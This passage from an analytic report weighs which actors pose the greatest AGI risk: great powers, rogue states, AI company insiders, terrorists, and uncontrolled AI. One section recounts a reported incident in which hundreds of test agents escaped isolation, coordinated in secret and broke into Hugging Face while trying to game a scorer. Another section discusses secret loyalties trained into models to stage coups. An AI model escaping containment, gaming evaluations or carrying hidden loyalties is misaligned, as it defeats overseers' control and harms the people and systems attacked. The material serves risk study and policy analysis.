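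This objection does defeat the inference from repression at home to conquest abroad. It is weaker against the claim that a Chinese AGI could cause a catastrophe, because a permanent dictatorship over 1.4 billion people would be a catastrophe even if China never invaded another country. Anthropic also points out that China's surveillance exports have already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. A ruler who doesn't need soldiers to control his own people might also need fewer of them to fight a war, though this is speculation.

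The same distinction applies to the United States. Anthropic's preferred scenario gives one country a growing lead, which is the position Amodei considers dangerous. He finds it acceptable because the country is a democracy and has allies, so his argument depends heavily on whether it would stay a democracy while holding that lead.

### How a race could lead to war

A great power could also cause a catastrophe without taking over anything. It might start a war because it feared what a rival's AGI would do, or the rival might attack first because it feared the great power's AGI.

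Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee how AGI might endanger the United States. His testimony drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd, a colleague at the research organisation RAND, and its five problems are:

| Problem | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A sudden breakthrough gives one side a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that disables the enemy's means of reply |
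| Systemic shifts | AGI changes how armies and economies work, and the countries that adopt it best gain power |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI coaches people without training through the making of dangerous weapons |
| Artificial entities | An AGI acts independently and resists being turned off |
| Instability | The race for AGI brings on a conflict |

Three of the five problems Mitre lists, wonder weapons, systemic shifts in power and instability, mostly concern strong states. A fourth concerns nonexperts, but even they would depend on an AGI that somebody else had built. Mitre doesn't rank the five, however, so his list is not evidence that strong states are the worst danger.

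The instability comes largely from what governments believe. A government considering a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a rival from acquiring a capability it does not yet have, might reason like this:

strike if p × L > C

Here *p* is the government's estimate of the chance that its rival will get a decisive weapon, *L* is what the government would lose if that happened, and *C* is the expected cost of striking. If, for illustration, *L* is 100 and *C* is 20, the government would strike once *p* rose above 20%. An intelligence report that raised its estimate from 10% to 30% would be enough to start a war, even if the report were completely wrong.

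*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays that differ on how likely this is. The political scientist James Fearon thinks the great powers will remain as vulnerable to one another's nuclear weapons as they are now. An attacker planning to destroy a rival's whole arsenal could never test the plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons around or keep its systems off the network. In the formula, nuclear retaliation makes *C* enormous. If *C* were also 100, no value of *p* could justify striking.

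Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, and might wrongly believe that a first strike would work or that a rival was about to make one possible. He also notes that a government could attack covertly, by sabotaging or hacking a data centre or murdering its engineers, and hope that nobody could prove who did it. That makes *C* look small again. A covert attack is probably the more worrying kind, since a government that would never start a nuclear war might well order one, and a rival that correctly guessed who was responsible might retaliate.

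The contributors also differ on what governments should do. Sarah Kreps, who thinks the danger lies in a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, argues that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the problem, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Both could be partly right, since openness would help prevent mistaken attacks and haste would make accidents more likely. But rivals in a hurry would probably not be that open.

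In an interview with RAND, Mitre said that an American crash programme like the Manhattan Project might spur China to race, but that a moratorium might let China or another country get ahead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first. That would make sense if the race has no clear finish. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the opposite assumption, common among American policymakers, that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. The more firmly the American and Chinese governments believe that, the larger *L* looks to them.

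The formula for total risk starts with the chance that an actor gets AGI, but a war over AGI could break out before anyone had it. Counting only what people do with AGI therefore understates the danger from the leaders. A rogue state with no AI industry adds little to this danger, because nobody needs to bomb its data centres to stop it from winning the race to AGI. Fearon nevertheless thinks the main threat to national security is that AGI could put weapons of mass destruction and tools of mass subversion into the hands of individuals and small groups. This worries him more than war between great powers.

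### Companies and insiders

An AI company has no army, but it has access to its models before anyone else and may sell them to people who control armies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

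An ordinary coup needs officers to join in, soldiers to obey and officials to keep the country running afterwards, so any of them can wreck the plan by refusing. The Forethought report identifies three ways AI could remove the need for their cooperation. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone senior at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots passed every security test and later carried out a coup on that person's behalf. Or a few people inside a company or government could keep the strongest systems to themselves, and use them for cyberattacks, weapons design, persuasion and planning until nobody could stop them.

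The most distinctive danger from companies is a secret loyalty trained into a model. Other people might notice a president filling the army with personally loyal machines, but if an engineer tampered with a model's training, they might see only the model behaving normally. If the government then bought that model for its armed forces, the engineer could stage a coup without an army of his own. Nobody has yet staged a coup like this, so the argument is based on how one would work and can't be used to estimate how often anyone would try.

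Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to set and enforce rules against misusing AI in this way, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the companies more closely, and buy the AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A conspirator would then have to corrupt several suppliers' models, which is much harder than corrupting one.

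Some of these safeguards conflict with the precautions that people recommend against rogue states. If a company gives more outsiders access to its best model, no insider has a monopoly on it, but North Korean hackers have more accounts and computers to attack. Sharing access without sharing the model weights would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people attempting such a coup would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power, so the plotters might cause a catastrophe even if they failed to become dictators.

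The dangers from companies and governments overlap. In June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. Earlier that month, the company was reported to have placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. The order is evidence that a company can't do whatever it likes with a powerful model, but it also shows how much control a government can claim over such models without explaining itself.

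Amodei wants the government to have more of this power, under stricter rules. Independent testers would have to examine the most powerful models for their risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. He wants protections against political favouritism in those decisions. These four risks do not include insiders seizing power, although he separately proposes that autonomous weapons be subject to court orders and legislation. In his earlier essay he suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, use AI for propaganda, or let individuals use huge amounts of compute without accounting for it, but such a promise would mostly restrain people who already intended to behave well.

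### What courts, voters and competitors can prevent

The obvious objection is that leading democracies and their companies face domestic checks. Judges can block an order, voters can remove a government, and journalists and employees can expose a plot. A company that frightens its customers may lose them to a competitor. Kim Jong Un faces none of these checks at home. Anyone who takes them seriously will think the United States much less likely than North Korea to misuse AGI, and so will put its conditional risk far lower.

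The reply works better for some leaders than for others. China has rivals abroad and companies that compete with one another, but its voters can't remove the CCP and its courts don't restrain it. This difference is partly why Amodei ranks the CCP first, and grouping the United States and China together as "leading states" hides it.

Even in democracies, some checks on government power depend on conditions that AGI might change. A court order works because officials and soldiers obey it, but a machine that obeys only the president would not. Elections come every few years, whereas Amodei warns that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses in the time it can take Congress to act. Foreign rivals restrain a government only while they can keep up. If Anthropic's preferred scenario came true, the United States would have less to fear from China and would depend more on its own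 institutions to restrain its government.

Competition between companies stops any one of them from controlling everything, but it also rewards whoever releases a model first. Anthropic worries that close competition with Chinese laboratories would push American companies to skip safety measures, and Brundage thinks commercial rivalry already has this effect. Ding cites a theoretical paper that found extra competitors made matters worse when the technology was weak and better when it was stronger.

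In the invented example at the start, the great power was 40 times as likely as the rogue state to get AGI. If both could do equal harm, the checks on the great power would have to keep its conditional risk below a fortieth of the rogue state's for it to contribute less total risk. If the great power could do ten times as much harm, the checks would have to keep its conditional risk below a four-hundredth of the rogue state's.

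The claim that a rogue state would be more dangerous than a leading one is believable for a deliberate plague, which an American president would have almost no reason to release and many officials would refuse to help with. It is much harder to believe for a war begun by mistake. Courts and voters have little chance to prevent such a war when a government acts in secret and in a hurry. Washington or Beijing could also start one by misjudging how close the other is to AGI, and North Korea's record of breaking commitments has no bearing on that risk.

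## The case that non-state groups or uncontrolled AI are the greater danger

Even a hostile government has territory to lose and usually a ruler who wants to stay alive. Some people therefore worry more about terrorists and cults, which may have no territory and no wish to survive, and which might use AGI to make weapons that only states could once make. Other people worry most about an AI that nobody controls. They argue that if control fails, it will hardly matter whether the AI belonged to a rogue state or a company.

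People who worry more about non-state groups and people who worry more about uncontrolled AI both think that states are the wrong thing to focus on. They disagree about whether the greater danger is AGI that follows a terrorist's instructions or AGI that doesn't follow the instructions it is given.

### Groups with no territory to strike

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, accept that some states still run biological weapons programmes, but think a more significant risk may come from groups like Aum Shinrikyo and ISIS, or from disturbed individuals. They cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they expect the chance of an engineered pandemic to rise in proportion to that number. AI assistants could multiply the number of people with this ability many times.

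Under Bostrom's formula, the chance that at least one holder uses a weapon rises with the number of holders. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable person has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out a successful attack in a given year. With 30,000 capable people, the chance of at least one attack is about 3% a year. With 3 million, it is about 95%, even though each person is no more likely to attack.

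The calculation assumes that the newcomers would resemble the original 30,000. They might be more willing to attack, since they would have no scientific careers to lose. But they would probably be less able to do it, because an AI can give them a virologist's knowledge much faster than they can get a laboratory.

Threats of retaliation wouldn't deter a group that expects the world to end. Even a group that feared punishment would have no capital city to bomb, and the government of the country where it was hiding might be hunting it too. But governments can catch a group's members, whereas no foreign police force can search North Korea's laboratories. Most armed groups also want something that a pandemic would ruin, such as a homeland or converts. So the argument applies in full only to the few groups that have wanted mass death for its own sake.

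### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, led by Shoko Asahara, is the best-known test of what a non-state group can do, because it had much of what a small state has, except territory. By the mid-1990s it had roughly 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and members with university training in chemistry and biology. The police were slow to investigate it because it had legal status as a religion. According to the 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, it wanted to bring about the end of the world.

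The cult tried biological weapons first. In the early 1990s it repeatedly sprayed what it believed to be botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo, apparently without killing anyone. Its anthrax was a practically harmless vaccine strain. It had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, and in March 1995 five members released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 and injuring about 5,800. The cult had meant to make sarin by the ton, but its factory leaked and never reached full production. Its leaders also rushed the subway attack because they expected a police raid, and the sarin was impure.

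An AGI would have helped with some of this, since a competent adviser would have noticed that the anthrax was harmless. Advice might not have fixed the factory or given the cult more time before the police came. Its members were doing unfamiliar and dangerous work in secret, for a leader whose plans they couldn't easily question.

Aum had a motive that no government has shown, but it failed partly because it lacked a government's time and protection. If AGI made up for those disadvantages, the motive would matter much more. But Aum is only one case, and it killed far fewer than a million people despite having resources that few other terrorist groups have had.

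### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this directly. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks to work alone through five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but no chatbots. The other half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block answers about dangerous biology.

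On the main measure, completing the three central tasks, four of the 77 people with chatbots succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but even this gap fell just short of statistical significance.

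Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Chatbots might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it. People with chatbots tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

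The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one, because so few people finished the central tasks. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to finish them. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

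The trial can't show how much later models would help. Even GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended in August 2025. The models often gave wrong answers in one of the harder tasks, and a better model might not. People may also get better at using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, or as an estimate for AI connected to tools that automate laboratory work. But a terrorist would have to equip a laboratory, find materials and combine the separate steps into one project. The participants didn't have to do any of this, so the trial's estimate of 1.4 could be too high for a terrorist even with the same models.

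The trial also studied novices, which some of Aum's scientists were not. Hong and colleagues mention other research in which AI sped up the work of trained scientists, who are better at recognising a wrong answer. If that pattern holds, the people who gain most from AGI will be those who already know some biology. A few of them may be terrorists, but a state weapons programme employs many, so the pattern would support the case against North Korea more than the case against cults.

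Other assessments also suggest that what small groups can do with AI is still limited. A 2025 RAND report found that turning an AI's knowledge into a working biological weapon still takes specialised expertise and laboratory skill, according to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a society's survival, but that this might only reflect the technology of the time. They also did not expect it to be easy to keep AI away from such people, because users can get round a model's safeguards and open-weight models are not far behind the best models.

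AI has helped small groups more with hacking, which needs no laboratory. The Straits Times reports that an attacker used commercial AI models to break into nine Mexican government agencies, exposing about 400 million records. The crime was serious but fell far short of a catastrophe.

### Why the owner might not matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think it is a mistake to ask which owner of advanced AI would be most dangerous. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book's central claim is that anyone who builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

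People who consider uncontrolled AI the greater danger point to how these systems are made. Developers adjust a vast number of internal values until the AI behaves well in the situations they can test, rather than writing its goals in line by line. An AI could behave well in those tests for many different reasons, some of which would lead to very different behaviour once it was powerful enough to have new options. Whatever its goals, it would probably achieve more of them by gathering resources and preventing people from switching it off. People would then be competing with something that plans better than they do.

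This argument doesn't depend on who paid for the training. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Soares and Yudkowsky write that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". Kind and cruel governments alike would end up with an AI whose goals nobody had chosen.

They think the problem could be solved. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains that they would expect people to solve it by trial and error, as the pioneers of flight solved theirs, if anyone survived a failure to try again. With superintelligence there may be only one attempt, so MIRI's *The Problem* predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. That prediction leaves open the possibility that people might find a solution later.

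Kannegieter replied that the book's thesis depends on three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard it is to make an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, whether an AI with other goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. The answers also determine how much it matters who owns the AI. If the problem is hard but solvable, a careful developer is more likely to solve it than a careless one. If weaker systems misbehave first, a developer who investigates and stops will do better than one who covers it up.

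Amodei rejects the argument that theory alone shows disaster to be inevitable, or even probable. He thinks its proponents mistake a loose story about incentives for a proof and assume that an AI will pursue one narrow goal, whereas the models his company studies have learned many humanlike motives from human writing. He does accept a milder argument that, because training is unpredictable, some models will behave strangely, and a few of those behaviours may be both persistent and destructive. In his view, who owns an AI matters a good deal, because testing and careful training can lower the chance of failure.

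Soares and Yudkowsky are also describing a system much more capable than AGI as defined here. An AI that only matched skilled people might be controllable even if its successor was not. If AGI could do AI research, their argument would still matter soon after AGI, but it gives less reason to ignore who owns the first AGI than to ignore who owns its successors.

Even if they are right, a rogue state could undermine attempts to act on the argument. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposes in the online magazine Persuasion that governments ban superintelligence by international agreement. He thinks it is in no country's interest for anyone to build it, including that country itself. A regime that disagreed could defeat the ban by continuing development in secret. Miotti thinks inspectors could detect this for now, because the chips come from very few suppliers and the data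 centres are visible from space. He worries that within a few years the necessary equipment could shrink enough for terrorists to build such a system too. Such a group could end the world without wanting to, if it wrongly believed it could control the system.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack and had meant to keep each one isolated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had gone on to join the attack. OpenAI's own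 report gave no number, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face as a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Many of the agents had received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. The agents were not pursuing money or power. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The check they were trying to get round did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

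Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some agents refused to take part. This is very different from the contest that Soares and Yudkowsky describe, though it fits their point that training can produce aims developers didn't intend.

OpenAI is a leading AI company and employs specialists in this problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it still missed several warnings. A team noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

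A METR report from May 2026, produced with help from four leading companies, had already documented 44 smaller incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments.

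How close the July incident came to catastrophe is a matter of judgment. The agents took some private data and passwords, and nobody died. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). There is no scale for checking that figure. The investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, and they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied to them.

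The attack shows that a leading company can lose control of hundreds of agents for days without knowing it. It supports concerns about AI companies as well as uncontrolled AI, because the company had built the models itself and no thief or rogue state was involved.

### Whether a careless owner would be worse

OpenAI's findings suggest that a sanctioned state running a stolen frontier model with few specialists and no safeguards would have more trouble with it than OpenAI normally does. After the attack, the company tested how often its model tried to break into the systems around it, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. The company also calculated that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, had it been running.

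Those protections are separate from the model weights, so a thief who copied only the weights wouldn't get them. He could build substitutes, but he would need specialists he was short of. He might also make the model itself less safe. A regime that wanted an AI for hacking would have a reason to train away its reluctance to hack. That reluctance sometimes helped in July, when a few agents even acted to stop others from transferring private data. An AI trained never to object to a break-in might be less likely to object to breaking into its owner's systems, though nobody seems to have tested this.

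Safety depends on people as well as software. OpenAI's staff had little to fear from reporting what they had seen, yet they failed to convey its importance. Officials under a dictator have more reason to keep quiet. OpenAI also paused some of its training afterwards, at considerable cost, but a ruler who thought his survival depended on the AI might keep it running.

This evidence is limited because the hundredfold figure comes from OpenAI's own test of one kind of task, and the METR team's work did not cover checking the company's safeguards. The figure compares two ways one company runs a model, and a state might do better or worse than either. OpenAI had the protections but left them off for these tests, so even an owner that has safeguards can be careless about using them.

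The argument that a sanctioned state would do less damage starts from its shortage of compute. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the agents had many chances to find one another. OpenAI reports that they achieved far more by pooling their work than any could have alone, and that the agents mainly responsible used an exceptionally large amount of computation. A state with few chips would have to run fewer agents or give each one less computation.

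The two effects work against each other. Suppose a leading company runs 1,000 times as many agents as the state, but each of the state's agents is 100 times as likely to do something dangerous. The company's agents would still do ten times as many dangerous things. If the company ran only 100 times as many agents, the two totals would be equal. These numbers are invented, except for the hundredfold difference in likelihood, which is borrowed from OpenAI's figure.

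Counting agents is useful only while the AI stays on its first owner's computers. In July the agents gained full control of a Hugging Face server and administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An AI that escaped from a small data centre might run on other people's computers, and its first owner's shortage of chips would then no longer limit it. Generous and colleagues point to research on whether models can copy their own weights and install themselves on rented machines. They think a powerful AI that did this might be impossible to deter, because sanctions and military force might not matter to it.

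A regime could physically separate its AI from every outside network, which would be stronger than the isolation that failed at OpenAI, where the agents found flaws in software connected to the internet. But an AI with no connection couldn't steal cryptocurrency or attack a foreign power grid, which are among the things a regime like North Korea's would most want it to do.

A thief also gets a model that its developer has already run. A model that would escape from any owner would probably have escaped from its developer first, so the theft would add little to the danger. Soares and Yudkowsky's argument implies roughly this. Theft adds the most danger when the developer's safeguards are just good enough to control the model and the thief doesn't have them. OpenAI's hundredfold figure suggests that safeguards can make that much difference to a model's behaviour, at least for now.

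## Who could develop AGI first

The first AGI will very probably come from an American company or, failing that, a Chinese one, because only these two countries have the resources to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. If AGI already exists, as some people think, an American company built it. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's progress, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States.

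### What a frontier model requires

Chips are the hardest thing to get. At the end of 2025 the largest data centre in operation was Colossus in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had the equivalent of about 275,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. That many H200s, at up to 700 watts each, would need about 190 megawatts for the chips alone, roughly as much electricity as 150,000 American homes use. Companies were already building larger centres.

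An H200 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they do useful work 40% of the time. Training a model on all of Colossus for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, would then take:

275,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 9 × 10^26 operations

This is only a rough guide to the size of a frontier training run, and it goes out of date quickly. McGuire estimates that the compute used for such runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, so a developer has to double its compute about every six months to stay at the frontier.

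Developing AGI takes a great deal of money. *United States vs China*, a market commentary by Heffernan (2026), cites a Goldman Sachs projection that capital spending in 2026 will be $764 billion in the United States and $102 billion in China. McGuire similarly found American cloud companies outspending Chinese ones by seven to one. American companies also find it easier to earn the money back. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

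China is ahead in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, ten times as much as the United States, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. It also has plenty of researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and more and more of them stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours. Those who leave often go to the United States, partly for the salaries and partly for access to far more compute, as Dan Wang explains in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The last requirement is data (huge quantities of text, code and worked problems), which Anthropic counts among China's strengths.

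China lacks chips and, to a lesser extent, money. McGuire says that China equals or surpasses America in everything that goes into AI except access to compute.

### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates put Chinese models between six and nine months behind American ones. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra gave that range in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a Freeman Spogli Institute podcast from the summer of 2026, and OpenAI's Sasha Baker guessed about six months. Both companies want Washington to act against Chinese competitors who copy their models, so their estimates need independent support. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities provides some, showing an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

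The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, on nine sets of problems and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. CAISI is hardly neutral, but it chose its tests before seeing any results and kept some of the tests private so that developers couldn't train models on them.

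By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap between the US and China had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference at around 3%.

A gap of 3% and a gap of eight months may both be accurate, because the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on a set of competition maths problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A test can no longer show how far apart models are once they can answer nearly every question on it. The harder tests are better evidence about AGI, which would have to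 do difficult work that nobody had prepared it for.

Chinese models still lagged behind the frontier in the second half of 2026. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, was significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might grow to nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

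People disagree more about how large the lead would be if Chinese companies had to manage alone. Chhabra thinks it would be closer to 18 months without distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates only 13 to 14 months, even though it assumes that Chinese companies could not follow American ones in any way, whether by distilling their models or by copying methods they have already proved. If losing all of this help would add about seven months to the lead, losing distillation alone can't add the nine to twelve that Chhabra's figures imply. His estimate therefore looks high, though nobody can observe what would happen if the copying stopped.

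If China's lag stays near its average, a Chinese company would build an AGI within a year of the first American one. It could be one of many companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three top American companies with dozens of strong Chinese developers that take turns in the lead.

### Huawei's share of computing power

China could rely less on American technology if it made enough good chips of its own. In its *2028* paper Anthropic cited a projection that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The figures match McGuire's. He took the performance of each chip from the two companies' published plans and multiplied it by the number he expected them to make:

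| Year | Huawei chips, middle case | Huawei chips, high case | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million |

The 4% and 2% come from McGuire's high case, which he considered very aggressive. In his middle case, Huawei's share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Even in the high case, Huawei makes 40% as many chips as Nvidia in 2027 but only 2% as much computing power, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster.

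McGuire wants to keep American export controls, and low figures for Huawei support his argument. But his high case was closer to what happened in 2025. The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped that year, according to Tom's Hardware. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, halfway between McGuire's two cases. By its estimate, that equals 880,000 Nvidia H100s, an older chip used as a common measure, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's own output. Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's, so the projection Anthropic cited still looks accurate.

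Whether Huawei could do much better depends on memory. An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory, which China makes little of. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if they used all their advanced capacity on them. Most would be useless for lack of memory. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks abroad before the United States banned the sales in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply, it would reach only 11%.

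Huawei's chips are also harder to use. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still had to go back to Nvidia's.

All this understates how much compute Chinese companies have, because much of it comes from American chips. According to IDC, Nvidia shipped 2.2 million AI chips to China in 2025, more than all the Chinese chipmakers combined. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and use smuggled ones. Wang thinks the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China, while 80,000 Hours says roughly 16 times. The estimates may differ partly because nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Chinese companies have stayed within a year of the frontier despite having far less compute on either estimate.

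### Europe, the Gulf, Russia and Iran

Europe's best-known AI developer is Mistral, a French company that trains its own models. Anthropic says that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded and highly talented laboratories trying to build the most advanced models. Anthropic competes with Mistral, but Epoch AI's index supports the claim, since no European model has led the index since 2023.

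The Gulf states have money, energy and an increasing number of chips. The United States planned to sell the United Arab Emirates 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in 2025, and McGuire calculates that these would match half of the AI chips Huawei produced in China that year. But the Emirates need American permission to buy the chips and have to import most of their specialists. They would therefore struggle to overtake the companies they depend on, and are more likely to host AGI that someone else developed.

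Russia has strong mathematicians and its own language models, such as GigaChat from the state-controlled bank Sberbank. Western governments cut off its legal supply of advanced chips after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and it has no manufacturer comparable even to Huawei. This report classes Russia as a great power, not a rogue state, but its chance of building AGI looks more like Iran's than China's.

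Iran has good engineering universities, and in 2025 it announced a prototype of a national AI platform. But it has spent decades under American sanctions, suffers frequent power cuts, and has recently been at war. It can adapt models built elsewhere, but there is no sign that it could train a frontier model.

### North Korea's programme

North Korea first wanted AI to automate farms, factories and transport, where it was short of workers and materials, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (February 2026). More recently it has turned to AI for weapons and hacking. Its military intelligence agency has reportedly set up an AI unit called Research Center 227 near the universities that train the country's best programmers.

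North Korea has long placed some of its programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names, mainly to earn money. Some now look for jobs in AI development to learn on the job and take the technology home. An investigator watched one of them get through an interview by feeding the questions to a chatbot. About 20 other companies showed interest in hiring the same worker that day, all for jobs related to AI development.

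This could give North Korea some capable engineers, but not a frontier laboratory. 38 North describes a government that often prefers easier options to original development. For example, its programmers have taken free software from the code-sharing site GitHub and changed very little before using it. A state with that habit would be more likely to modify somebody else's model than to train its own.

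North Korea's hardware supports the same conclusion. In a November 2026 newspaper column, *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, Kim says that the country reportedly uses older server chips, consumer graphics cards and mobile processors for jobs such as analysing reconnaissance images and controlling drones. The OECD's *North Korea Uses Banned AI Hardware to Boost Crypto Theft*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, says that export controls forbid North Korea to have some of its Nvidia chips, but doesn't identify or count those chips.

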